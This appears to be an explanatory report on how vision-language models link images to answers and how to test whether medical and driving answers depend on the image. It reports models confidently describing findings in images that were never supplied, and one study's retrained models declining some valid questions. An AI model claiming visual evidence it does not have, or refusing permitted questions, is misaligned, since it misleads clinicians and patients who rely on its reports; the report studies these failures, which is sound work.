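# Diagnosing grounding failures inside vision-language models used in high-stakes settings

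## How a vision-language model connects an image to its words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, coordinates or actions. Hospitals can use VLMs to draft reports from chest radiographs, engineers are trying them out in automated driving, and software agents use them to read screenshots and choose where to click. People who rely on a VLM's answer assume that it is grounded, meaning that it depends on the parts of the image relevant to the question. A grounding failure is an answer that appears to be based on the image although the image does not support it or had no influence on it. An ungrounded answer can still be correct. For example, a model that replies "no fluid" to every chest film, regardless of what the film shows, will be right about most patients.

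The harm a failure causes depends mostly on what happens next. If a model wrongly reports a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, the patient may get another scan or an unnecessary needle in the chest. If the model misses a real effusion, the heart failure, infection or cancer behind it may go untreated for longer. In driving, people have less time to catch a mistake. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the VLM makes a high-level decision for a separate driving module, and others in which it produces the trajectory itself. Missing a pedestrian can then cause a collision, and detecting one who isn't there can cause hard braking with traffic behind. When an agent operates a computer, clicking the wrong button can delete a file or send a payment,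 and the agent's next step starts from the resulting screen.

The wrong answer alone is not enough to identify what went wrong. As Theodoridis and colleagues point out, the part of the model that processes the picture may have missed the detail, the part that passes it to the language model may have degraded it, or the language model may have received it but not used it. These causes need different repairs, and telling them apart requires some idea of how the parts fit together.

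### From pixels to image tokens

Suppose someone gives a model a chest radiograph and asks, "Is there a pleural effusion?", and the model answers, "Yes, a small one on the left." This hypothetical model has the same design as MedGemma 4B, a medical VLM from Google whose weights anyone can download. It has the three parts that Theodoridis and colleagues find in most open models: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

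The software resizes the radiograph to 896 × 896 pixels. The vision encoder then divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. This encoder, SigLIP, was trained on images paired with text. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google then tuned it on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, but 32.6 million of those used crops from microscope slides, so radiographs were a small part of the medical data. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch at the base of the left lung already contains some information about the rest of the chest.

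An input of 4,096 vectors would be long for the language model, so the next step shrinks the grid. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for Gemma 3, the general-purpose model on which MedGemma builds. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 × 16. The projector, here a single learned matrix, then converts each of the 256 averages to the width of the language model, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4B version. The resulting vectors are called image tokens. Each represents one patch of the image and enters the language model alongside the word tokens.

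After the averaging, each "patch" covers 56 × 56 pixels, or 2.5 cm a side if the radiograph covers 40 cm of the patient. A thin wedge of fluid might fill part of one patch and be averaged with the lung and rib around it. The fluid is not necessarily lost, since the encoder can record a small feature strongly enough to survive averaging, but this is one place to look for a loss. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that the fixed resolution can make small objects disappear from large or elongated images, and it describes an optional remedy of cutting the image into crops and encoding each separately.

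Other open models vary the recipe, and some of the variations matter for diagnosis:

- LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model, takes a 336 × 336 image and keeps all 576 patches of a 24 × 24 grid, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. Its projector is a small two-layer network.
- Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It also adds features from intermediate encoder layers to the outputs of the first three language-model layers, a design that Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, examine in detail. Blanking the image tokens at the input of such a model leaves another way in for the picture.
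- In Gemma 4 the maximum number of image tokens is a setting, from 70 to 1,120, as the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains. The 12B version has no vision encoder at all: *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes how pixel patches go straight to the language model. "The encoder missed it" cannot be the explanation for an error there.

### Attention

The language model now has one sequence containing 256 image tokens and the word tokens of the question. It passes this sequence through a stack of layers (34 in this model), each with an attention step and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so the radiograph's tokens can influence the word "Yes" only through attention at some layer.

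Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the formula that these models still use:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the receiving position's query and another position's key gives a score for how well the two match. The model divides each score by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The softmax then turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. The output is the weighted average of the values.

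Suppose the invented radiograph has only four patches, with the fluid in the lower right one. The query at the last position of the question is (2, 0, 2, 0), so $d_k$ is 4 and its square root is 2. To keep the example simple, the two entries of each value vector stand for "fluid" and "bone", though the entries of real value vectors have no such labels.

| Patch | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value (fluid, bone) |
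|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 2) |
| Upper right | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 2) |
| Lower left | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (1, 0) |
| Lower right | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.81 | (4, 0) |

The output's fluid entry is 0.11 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 3.35, and its bone entry is 0.16. The question's last position receives a strong signal for fluid, nearly all of it from the correct patch.

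If only the value of the lower right patch changed, to (0, 0), the attention weights would stay the same because they depend only on queries and keys. A heat map of attention over the radiograph would look the same and be just as reassuring, but the fluid entry of the output would fall to 0.11. Attention weights show which positions a component reads from, but not what information it takes from them or whether the answer uses that information.

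Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices. The unit that performs one of them is called an attention head. It copies information from some token positions to others, using weights it computes from the input.

Models differ in which tokens can attend to which others. Language models normally block attention to later positions, so image tokens placed before the question can't draw on it. PaliGemma, another Google model, removes that restriction and lets image tokens attend to the question, as *PaliGemma* (2024) explains. In Gemma 3, image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, according to Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. The token for the left lung base can therefore hold information about the heart or the right lung, and Du and colleagues give the same caution about their own models.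 Because of this mixing, deleting a token is not quite the same as deleting a region of the picture.

The distance between an image and the answer can also matter. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the previous 1,024 tokens. A single radiograph fits easily within that span, but a CT scan that MedGemma 1.5 reads as 85 slices takes up 21,760 tokens, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The answer tokens can attend directly to most of those slices only in the remaining layers.

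### The residual stream

At every position the model keeps a running vector, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream and treated it as the channel through which all layers communicate. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, write the same account for LLaVA. With $h_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $o_{j,i}^l$ for the output of head $j$ and $F_i^l$ for the output of the feed-forward network,

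$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+\sum_j o_{j,i}^{l}+F_i^{l}$$

After the last layer, each token's vector is the sum of its initial vector and the outputs of every attention head and feed-forward network along the way. To produce a word, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by another matrix to get a score for each entry in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. This procedure does not record whether the chosen token's score came from the image tokens or from language patterns the model learned in training.

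Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each term contributed. Suppose that in the invented case "Yes" scores 2.0 points higher than "No", which makes it about seven times as probable. A head that reads the lower right patch contributes 1.9 points of that lead, the initial vector and the feed-forward networks contribute 0.4, and all the other heads contribute −0.3. Setting that one head's output to zero reduces the lead to 0.1, so the two answers become almost equally probable. The researcher could also replace the head's output with the one it produced for a healthy chest, leaving every other term in that layer unchanged.

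Removing a component's output can also change what later layers add, since they read the altered stream and may compensate for the change or amplify it. The effect of a removal should therefore be measured by running the rest of the model again. Normalisation complicates the sum too. Elhage and colleagues set aside the steps that rescale vectors between layers, reasoning that neighbouring weights can mostly absorb them. Gemma 3 normalises both before and after its attention steps, so removing one head also changes the scale of what the other heads in that layer add.

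### Three things that "grounding" can mean

This report defines grounding as dependence on the image. Other authors use the word to mean pointing to the right region, or identifying which region matters medically. A model can fail at any one of these and succeed at the other two.

Pointing is the easiest to check because the model returns coordinates that someone can compare with an expert's. *RadSight* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to draw a box around a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The reference box covers about 2% of the image. The model's box includes the right place but covers 32% of the image. A model can draw poor boxes and still identify findings well. In Google's published results, the first MedGemma 4B scored 88.9 out of 100 for naming five chest findings, but its boxes for anatomical regions overlapped the reference boxes by only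 3.1%. Version 1.5, after training on boxes, reached 38.0% overlap, and its score for findings barely changed (89.5). The earlier model apparently lacked a way to express location more than it lacked information about the chest.

A model can draw a correct box even when its answer doesn't depend on the area inside it. Suppose the request for the invented radiograph includes the words "follow-up of known left effusion". The model draws a correct box at the base of the left lung and, when asked which area matters for an effusion, names that one. Then a tester paints healthy lung over the area, and the model still answers "Yes" because its answer came from the words of the request. Inspecting the box would not have revealed this, so dependence is the sense of grounding that matters most in finding out why a model gave an answer.

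*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic grounding, knowing what is medically relevant, from visual grounding, the ability to locate and interpret the relevant region. For example, pleural fluid tends to collect in the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall, and blunts it. A model might outline this corner on request and say correctly whether it is blunted, with an answer that changes when the corner changes. But if its training never tied blunted corners to fluid, it might judge whether there is an effusion by the size of the heart. Better vision would not help this model, which needs medical training. Comparing papers on this topic is difficult because Liu and colleagues use "visual grounding" for both finding a region and reading it correctly, while others use it only for drawing a box around the region.

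### Unfamiliar images and access to the inside

All of this can hold for one collection of images and fail on another. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained or tested on and the images it is used on. For example, a patient too ill to stand has the radiograph taken lying down. The fluid then spreads out behind the lung, where it appears as a faint haze and may leave the corner sharp. A model trained on upright films might miss it. An explanation of the model based on upright films might also fail, because the corner may no longer show the evidence that the heads carried from it.

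Developers often use a looser test for whether data is out of distribution. The *MedGemma Technical Report* applies the term to any dataset not used at any stage of development, including two of its public chest X-ray collections. Such data can still look much like the training data, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at an unusual hospital than the term implies.

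Researchers often use three techniques to study the inside of these models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (its intermediate vectors) to test whether a property, such as the presence of fluid, can be read from them. Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen positions to others to see how the answer changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the answer.

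Each of these requires reading or overwriting vectors in the middle of the computation, so a researcher needs the model's weights (the learned numbers in its matrices) on a machine they control. A commercial service usually returns only the text of the answer. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4's image encoder. The internal evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, many of them small. That is less of a drawback for driving, where the computers in vehicles cannot run large models. Theodoridis and colleagues chose models under 4 billion parameters for that reason. But a hospital that buys a closed system must either assume that findings about other models apply to it or test the system from the outside, by changing the image and observing the answer.

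## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

The simplest way to find out whether an image affected the answer is to change the image, ask the same question again and compare the answers. Testers use four main versions of this test, all of which work on closed systems. The examples here use the invented radiograph whose request mentions a "known left effusion".

| Test | What the tester sends | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
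|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The question with no image | Whether the text alone produces the answer | The model may refuse, or may use an image when it has one |
| Blanking | A uniform grey or black image | The same, with the vision encoder still running | A blank image is unusual, and the model may recognise it |
| Swapping | Another patient's chest film | Whether the answer follows this particular film | The other patient may have the same finding |
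| Masking | The film with the left lung base covered | Whether the answer depends on that region | The cover may look like disease, or other evidence may remain |

Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same film can produce different answers on different runs. A tester should first repeat the question with the original film to see how often the answer changes when the image does not.

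A change beyond that level shows that the image affects the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the request mentions an effusion and the film shows one, either could be enough for a "Yes", so the answer could stay the same without the film even if the model had been reading it correctly. A more informative test keeps the request but substitutes a film with no effusion, so that the two disagree.

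### Removing the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) tested models on 200 newly written questions about images, with no image attached. The question set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. A model should ask for the missing image. GPT-5 acted as judge and flagged every response that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The rest counted as "mirages", meaning confident answers about images that don't exist. On average, the tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time. Asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

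Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than their APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed that advantage. Hospital software could easily add such a line after an upload has failed. The researchers used the same line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them, and the common ones included heart attack and melanoma.

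Phantom-0 measures whether a model will answer without evidence. A second experiment comes closer to measuring whether a model ignores evidence it has. The team ran four models on six public benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

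The same team then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of vision, since its questions and answer options must contain patterns that give the answers away. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models, which had not gone through this training on the benchmark's own questions and may not have found the same patterns.

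Benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, to find questions that give away their answers without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that this catches fewer giveaways than removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did better in 23 subject categories and worse in five when it wasn't told. They suggest that a model that assumes an image is present draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. That may be right, but they call this explanation an inference, and the instruction to guess also changes the prompt, which could itself affect accuracy. Whatever the cause, a tester should remove the image without telling the model.

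These models date from 2025. The rates need measuring again on whatever version a hospital intends to use.

### The mirage score and chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise each pairing of a model and a benchmark with a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

A model that scores 0.60 without images and 0.80 with them has a mirage score of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. It is tempting to conclude that three quarters of its ability comes from the text. But if each question has four options, random guessing would already score 0.25. Subtracting that from both numbers gives

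$$\frac{0.60-0.25}{0.80-0.25}=\frac{0.35}{0.55}\approx 0.64$$

So the text accounts for about 64% of the accuracy above chance. The correction is larger when guessing is easier: a model that gets nothing from the text and scores 0.80 with images would still have a mirage score of 0.31 on four-option questions and 0.63 on yes/no questions. The VQA-RAD questions in *Mirage* were all yes/no, which helps explain why a radiology benchmark could score so high.

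The difference also matters in real data. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports the accuracy of small open models, with and without images, on medical questions where random guessing would score 25%. The last two columns below are calculated from those accuracies.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.7% | 32.9% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
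| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 39.2% | 32.3% | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 41.5% | 21.9% | 0.53 | −0.19 |

The researchers believe the value for SmolVLM2 is negative because the model defaults to one answer position when the image is missing. Its accuracy is then the share of questions whose correct answer is in that position. InternVL2-2B also scored exactly 21.9%, so both models may default to the same letter. When a model does this, 25% is not quite the right baseline, and the tester should also calculate the score for always choosing one letter.

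Asadi and colleagues also say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but some of their other figures don't fit this claim. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 758 of the 2,000 questions (37.9%) in MedXpertQA-MM, an expert-level medical set. With images, it scored 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points, which is slightly larger than its accuracy without them. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

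Average accuracy can hide how images affect answers to individual questions. If adding images corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model used the images. *JMed48k* (2026) avoids this by sorting 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams into four groups: those a model answers correctly both with and without the image, only with it, only without it, or in neither case.

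*Mirage* proposes a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. Each candidate model answers every question without images, and the tester deletes any question that at least one model got right. The tester then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With three models, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA (a microscopy set), 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

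The number of deleted questions overstates how many can be answered from the text, because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them, even if the text contained no clues. The filter also keeps questions that a model gets wrong when it relies on the text. That would explain why GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

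### Blanking the image

Some software will not accept a visual question without an image, so testers send a blank one. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* with 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors. They chose questions that seemed to require the image and ran each one ten times per model.

| Model | Real image | Blank placeholder | Drop (points) |
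|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop as a sign of the strongest visual grounding of the four models. They also report that the drop was largely due to refusals. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, but it is little evidence of how much the model relies on a real one. A model that refuses blank images could still rely on the text when given a real one. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

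The small drops are also ambiguous. One question described a skin lesion's size, colour, texture and surface features in words, and GPT-4o diagnosed it correctly without the picture. The researchers did not check whether the exam was in the models' training data. With only 60 questions, each accuracy figure is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that models can pass a blank-image test and still answer from the wrong image. Before retraining, the study's ten base models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions paired with a blank or wrong image. Retraining cut this to 3–18% and eliminated unsupported answers for blank images. The remaining failures occurred when the image was genuine and of the right kind but belonged to a different question, so the models could still describe one patient's findings from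 another patient's film. The retrained models also declined to answer some questions whose images were valid.

### Swapping in another patient's image

Replacing an image with another real one keeps the input realistic. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. They asked each question with its real image, with a grey square, and with a random image from the same benchmark. One version had no extra medical training. The other two had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text-only questions and the other on questions with images.

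The version trained with images was the most accurate, at 58.8% compared with 56.5% for the untrained model. But swapping the image changed only 39.8% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the untrained model. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's grounding and that the other 60% of its answers did not depend on the image.

The second conclusion is too strong, because many of those answers should have stayed the same. If 40% of a hospital's chest films show an effusion, a perfect reader given two random films would answer "Yes" to both 16% of the time and "No" to both 36% of the time. A swap would therefore leave 52% of its answers unchanged. Choosing a replacement film with the opposite finding removes this problem.

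Changing fewer answers also may not mean weaker grounding. On VQA-RAD, the version trained with images changed 29% of its answers after a swap, compared with 43% for the untrained model, but its accuracy fell by 17 points, compared with 9. Many of the untrained model's changes may have been noise. These results are uncertain because each benchmark had only 100 questions. The most striking result was that the version trained on text did 9 points better on pathology questions with the wrong images, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero.

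Zafar and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for visual claims, which are statements that go beyond the question and use words for something visible, such as "irregular" or "left". Between 68% and 74% of responses contained one. According to the paper's formula and results, 38–43% of all responses combined a visual claim with an answer that stayed the same after the swap. These make up 53–61% of the responses with a visual claim. The abstract says that 38–43% "are ungrounded", which could be misread as a share of only the responses with visual claims.

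Some of those claims could have been true of both images, for the same reason as before. Others clearly weren't based on the image. When a chest X-ray replaced an abdominal CT scan, the version trained on text wrote that this kind of image doesn't show the liver well, then called the liver's size and shape normal. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) instead looks for visual claims that a model still makes after the image is removed. This avoids the ambiguity because there is no image that could support them.

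### Masking or cropping to a region

Masking tests something narrower, whether the answer depends on the part of the film that should matter. Fluid looks white on a radiograph, so a white rectangle over the lung base might look like an effusion, and a black one might look like air outside the lung. Painting in healthy lung is better than using either. Covering an equal area elsewhere on the film shows how much of the effect comes from altering the image at all.

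Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, apply the idea to each phrase in a report. Their method, CLEAR, splits the report into phrases, one per finding, and uses another model to locate the image region each phrase refers to. It then alters that region, has the original model write a new report and checks whether the phrase still appears. It also measures how well the phrase matches the image before and after the change. A trained classifier combines these signals into a risk score.

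If a statement in the report stays the same after the relevant part of the image is covered, that alone doesn't prove an error. Suppose a report correctly says "no pleural effusion". Covering the lung base with healthy lung gives the model no reason to change it. Findings spread across both lungs may also stay in the report, because the rest of the film still shows them. And if the model that locates the region picks the wrong one, the test covers something irrelevant.

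Cropping, the reverse of masking, keeps the relevant region and discards everything else. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, tested cropping on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They first asked the models to draw boxes around organs and lesions. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average overlap of 0.24 with the correct boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. A fixed box in the centre of every image scored 0.10. On queries that named a side of the body, GPT-5.1 put its box in the wrong half of the image 75% of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did.

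On 589 anatomy questions from the SLAKE benchmark, cropping the image to the correct box lowered all four models' accuracy on short-answer questions, by between 0.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 18.0 points for GPT-5.5 (from 84.8% to 66.8%). Cropping should have helped if the models answered badly because they looked in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues think the crop removed context, such as neighbouring organs and which side of the body is which. They acknowledge that they didn't separate this from the effect of an unusual, tightly cropped image, and they suggest comparing crops of the same size from random places. So a model's accuracy on a crop is a poor guide to whether it used that region in the full image. The experiments also didn't test the models without the image, so they don't show to what extent GPT-5.5 answers from text alone.

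### Why error rates don't measure dependence

Many evaluations of medical models count errors without changing the image. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest radiographs with three prompts each, and compared the 15,408 outputs with labels extracted from the radiologists' reports. Depending on the model, 61.9–82.3% of outputs invented or missed at least one finding. On radiographs with no labelled disease, GPT-5.1 reported disease in 54.0% of its outputs and Gemini 3 Flash in 89.1%.

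These rates matter for safety, but they don't measure whether a model's answers depend on the film, because a model can misread a film it uses or answer correctly without using it. In one part of Wang and Li's data, which used yes/no questions about specific findings, the correct answer was "Yes" 79% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rates, at about 21%, the same rate a model would get by answering "Yes" to everything. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the "Yes" cases and on the "No" cases, was 50.0% and 52.7%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.1 made more errors (29.8%) but had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, so its answers followed the films much more closely.

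### What the answer cannot reveal

Suppose a tester does all of this well, and the invented model outputs "Yes" for both the film with the effusion and a healthy patient's film, with the same request each time. The answer does not depend on the fluid, but the tester can't tell from this result whether the failure is in the encoder, the language model or the connection between them.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer given with an image was a mirage. Comparing it with the answer given without the image provides only an indirect label. To locate the failure, a researcher has to check whether the vectors at each stage of the model still carry the information about the fluid.

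## Finding out whether the model encoded what the image shows

Researchers usually check this with a linear probe. If a probe trained to detect effusions predicts well on new films, its input vectors contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### Building a probe

A tester would go through five steps:

1. Collect pairs of images that differ only in the property of interest, such as healthy films and copies with fluid painted in. In ordinary hospital data, films with fluid may also show more tubes and wires, and a probe could learn those instead.
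2. Run the model on every image with the same question, and save the activations from each layer of the vision encoder, the projector and each layer of the language model. Every layer produces one vector per token, so testers often average them into one vector per image to save storage.
3. Train a separate probe for each layer. The probe multiplies the entries of the vector $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and predicts "effusion" if the total $w \cdot h + b$ is positive.
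4. Test each probe on patients who contributed no films to the training set.
5. Ask the model the question about the same test films, and compare its accuracy with the probe's at each layer.

A probe trained on painted fluid might learn to recognise the painting rather than the fluid. A second test on real films would expose that.

For any one film, the comparison has four possible results.

| Probe | Model's answer | Likely explanation | What to check next |
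|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The property is readable, and the answer may or may not depend on it | Change the property inside the model and see whether the answer follows |
| Right | Wrong | Cognitive failure: the property is readable but the answer is still wrong | Whether the probe learned something else; whether rewording the question helps |
| Wrong | Right | The answer came from the text or a guess, or the property is encoded non-linearly | Swap the image; try a non-linear probe |
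| Wrong | Wrong | Perceptual failure: the property can't be read linearly from the activations | Probe earlier layers; keep the patches separate; try a non-linear probe |

A yes/no probe would be right half the time by guessing, so testers can't tell from one film which row applies. They need many similar films and, ideally, a count of how many fall in each row. Published studies often report only the overall accuracy of the probe and of the model. If the probe is right on 99% of films and the model on 50%, the probe must be right and the model wrong on at least 49% of films. If the figures are 89% and 87%, that share could be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

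### Probing small models on driving scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues, who introduced the terms perceptual and cognitive failure, built their image pairs in CARLA, a driving simulator that can render a scene again with one thing changed. They made two image sets for each of four properties:

- Presence: whether there is a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel, ahead.
- Count: how many pedestrians, or barrels, from zero to four.
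- Spatial relation: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking along.
- Orientation: whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, is heading left or right.

Each set has 500 images per answer at each distance, from 5 to 50 metres. In most sets, the researchers trained the probes on 400 of these, used 50 to help choose the training settings, and tested the probes on 50 from a different simulated town. They tested Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B, two versions of VST-3B (a model trained for spatial reasoning) and DriveFusionQA (trained for driving).

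The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among these six models at the shortest distance, which was 10 metres for the pedestrian's side of the road and 5 metres for everything else. The language-model probes used only the last token, whose vector determines the answer.

| Property | Guessing | Model's answers | Probe, last encoder layer | Probe, last language-model layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
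| Pedestrian present | 50% | 87.0–100% | 93.1–99.8% | 94.8–100% |
| Barrel present | 50% | 82.0–100% | 93.8–99.1% | 99.6–100% |
| Number of pedestrians | 20% | 75.8–86.5% | 61.3–74.4% | 82.2–88.9% |
| Number of barrels | 20% | 74.2–90.5% | 73.8–94.6% | 96.1–98.4% |
| Truck's blinker | 50% | 50.0–100% | 52.8–57.7% | 89.2–100% |
| Pedestrian's side of road | 50% | 63.0–100% | 62.6–73.6% | 97.9–100% |
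| Pedestrian's direction | 50% | 45.0–53.0% | 56.2–70.8% | 60.5–66.7% |
| Bicycle's direction | 50% | 38.0–50.0% | 70.1–86.2% | 75.0–87.0% |

At short distances, an object's presence became readable by the middle of the vision encoder and stayed readable to the end. Counts were partly readable in the encoder and became much more readable in the middle of the language model. For Ovis2.5 at 10 metres, accuracy on pedestrian counts rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

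The blinker results are harder to interpret because averaging all the patches discards their positions. The probe receives almost the same input for a truck with its left blinker on as for one with its right blinker on. The researchers also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and gave the probe both vectors. On the same rescaled measure, this raised accuracy in the encoder to about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. The encoder had kept the light's position without forming anything like a "left blinker" signal. That signal appeared within one or two middle layers of the language model, where the accuracy of the fully averaged probes jumped from roughly 10% to 90%.

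The results for orientation were different. With the two parts kept separate, probes could partly detect the pedestrian's direction in the middle of the encoder at 5 metres, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. However, the language model never turned this into a readable signal. In InternVL3.5, much of the information was lost at the projector. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the language model is the main bottleneck for orientation at short range.

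That makes the term "perceptual failure" a little misleading. The pedestrian's direction counts as one because it was hard to read at the last layer. Only the layer-by-layer results show that the encoder may have supplied enough information to work it out. The researchers suggest that a better vision encoder might fix perceptual failures, but in this case the encoder could be the wrong part to replace.

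### A readable blinker and a wrong answer

The blinker questions also produced the clearest cases of cognitive failure. InternVL3.5 answered at chance (50.0%), although a probe on its last token was right 99.9% of the time. DriveFusionQA also scored 50.0%, though its probe accuracy was 89.2%. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL answered every blinker question correctly.

After the last layer, only the scoring of the vocabulary remains. If $h$ is the final vector, and $w_{\text{Left}}$ and $w_{\text{Right}}$ are the output weights for those two words, the model prefers "Left" to "Right" when

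$$(w_{\text{Left}}-w_{\text{Right}})\cdot h>0$$

This is itself a linear probe with no constant term, and its weights come from the model's general training. A cognitive failure at this point means either that some set of weights separates the two cases but the model's own weights don't, or that a third word outscores the other two.

Theodoridis and colleagues found some evidence for the third-word explanation. They trained a classifier on the scores of all roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries but forced it to use only a few. In some cases the classifier matched the probe by using near-synonyms and variant spellings, such as several forms of "none". Those entries may have drawn probability away from the expected answer. In other cases no small group of words helped, so this can't be the whole explanation.

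The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers left out the list of possible answers and compared the probabilities of "Left" and "Right" directly, Ovis2.5 fell from 100% to 50% on the blinker, and so did Qwen3-VL on the pedestrian's side of the road. Cognitive failure therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it makes sense to try several wordings before retraining anything.

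### Distance

Probes detected an object's presence almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50 metres. The blinker and the bicycle's direction became hard or impossible to read from the encoder at 20 metres or more, and a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about a second and a half.

According to Theodoridis and colleagues, most of this loss arises in the vision encoder. The language model recovered some of it. In Ovis2.5, the rescaled accuracy for pedestrians at 50 metres rose by 32% between the language model's first and last layers. They suggest that the question helps the language model extract the relevant information.

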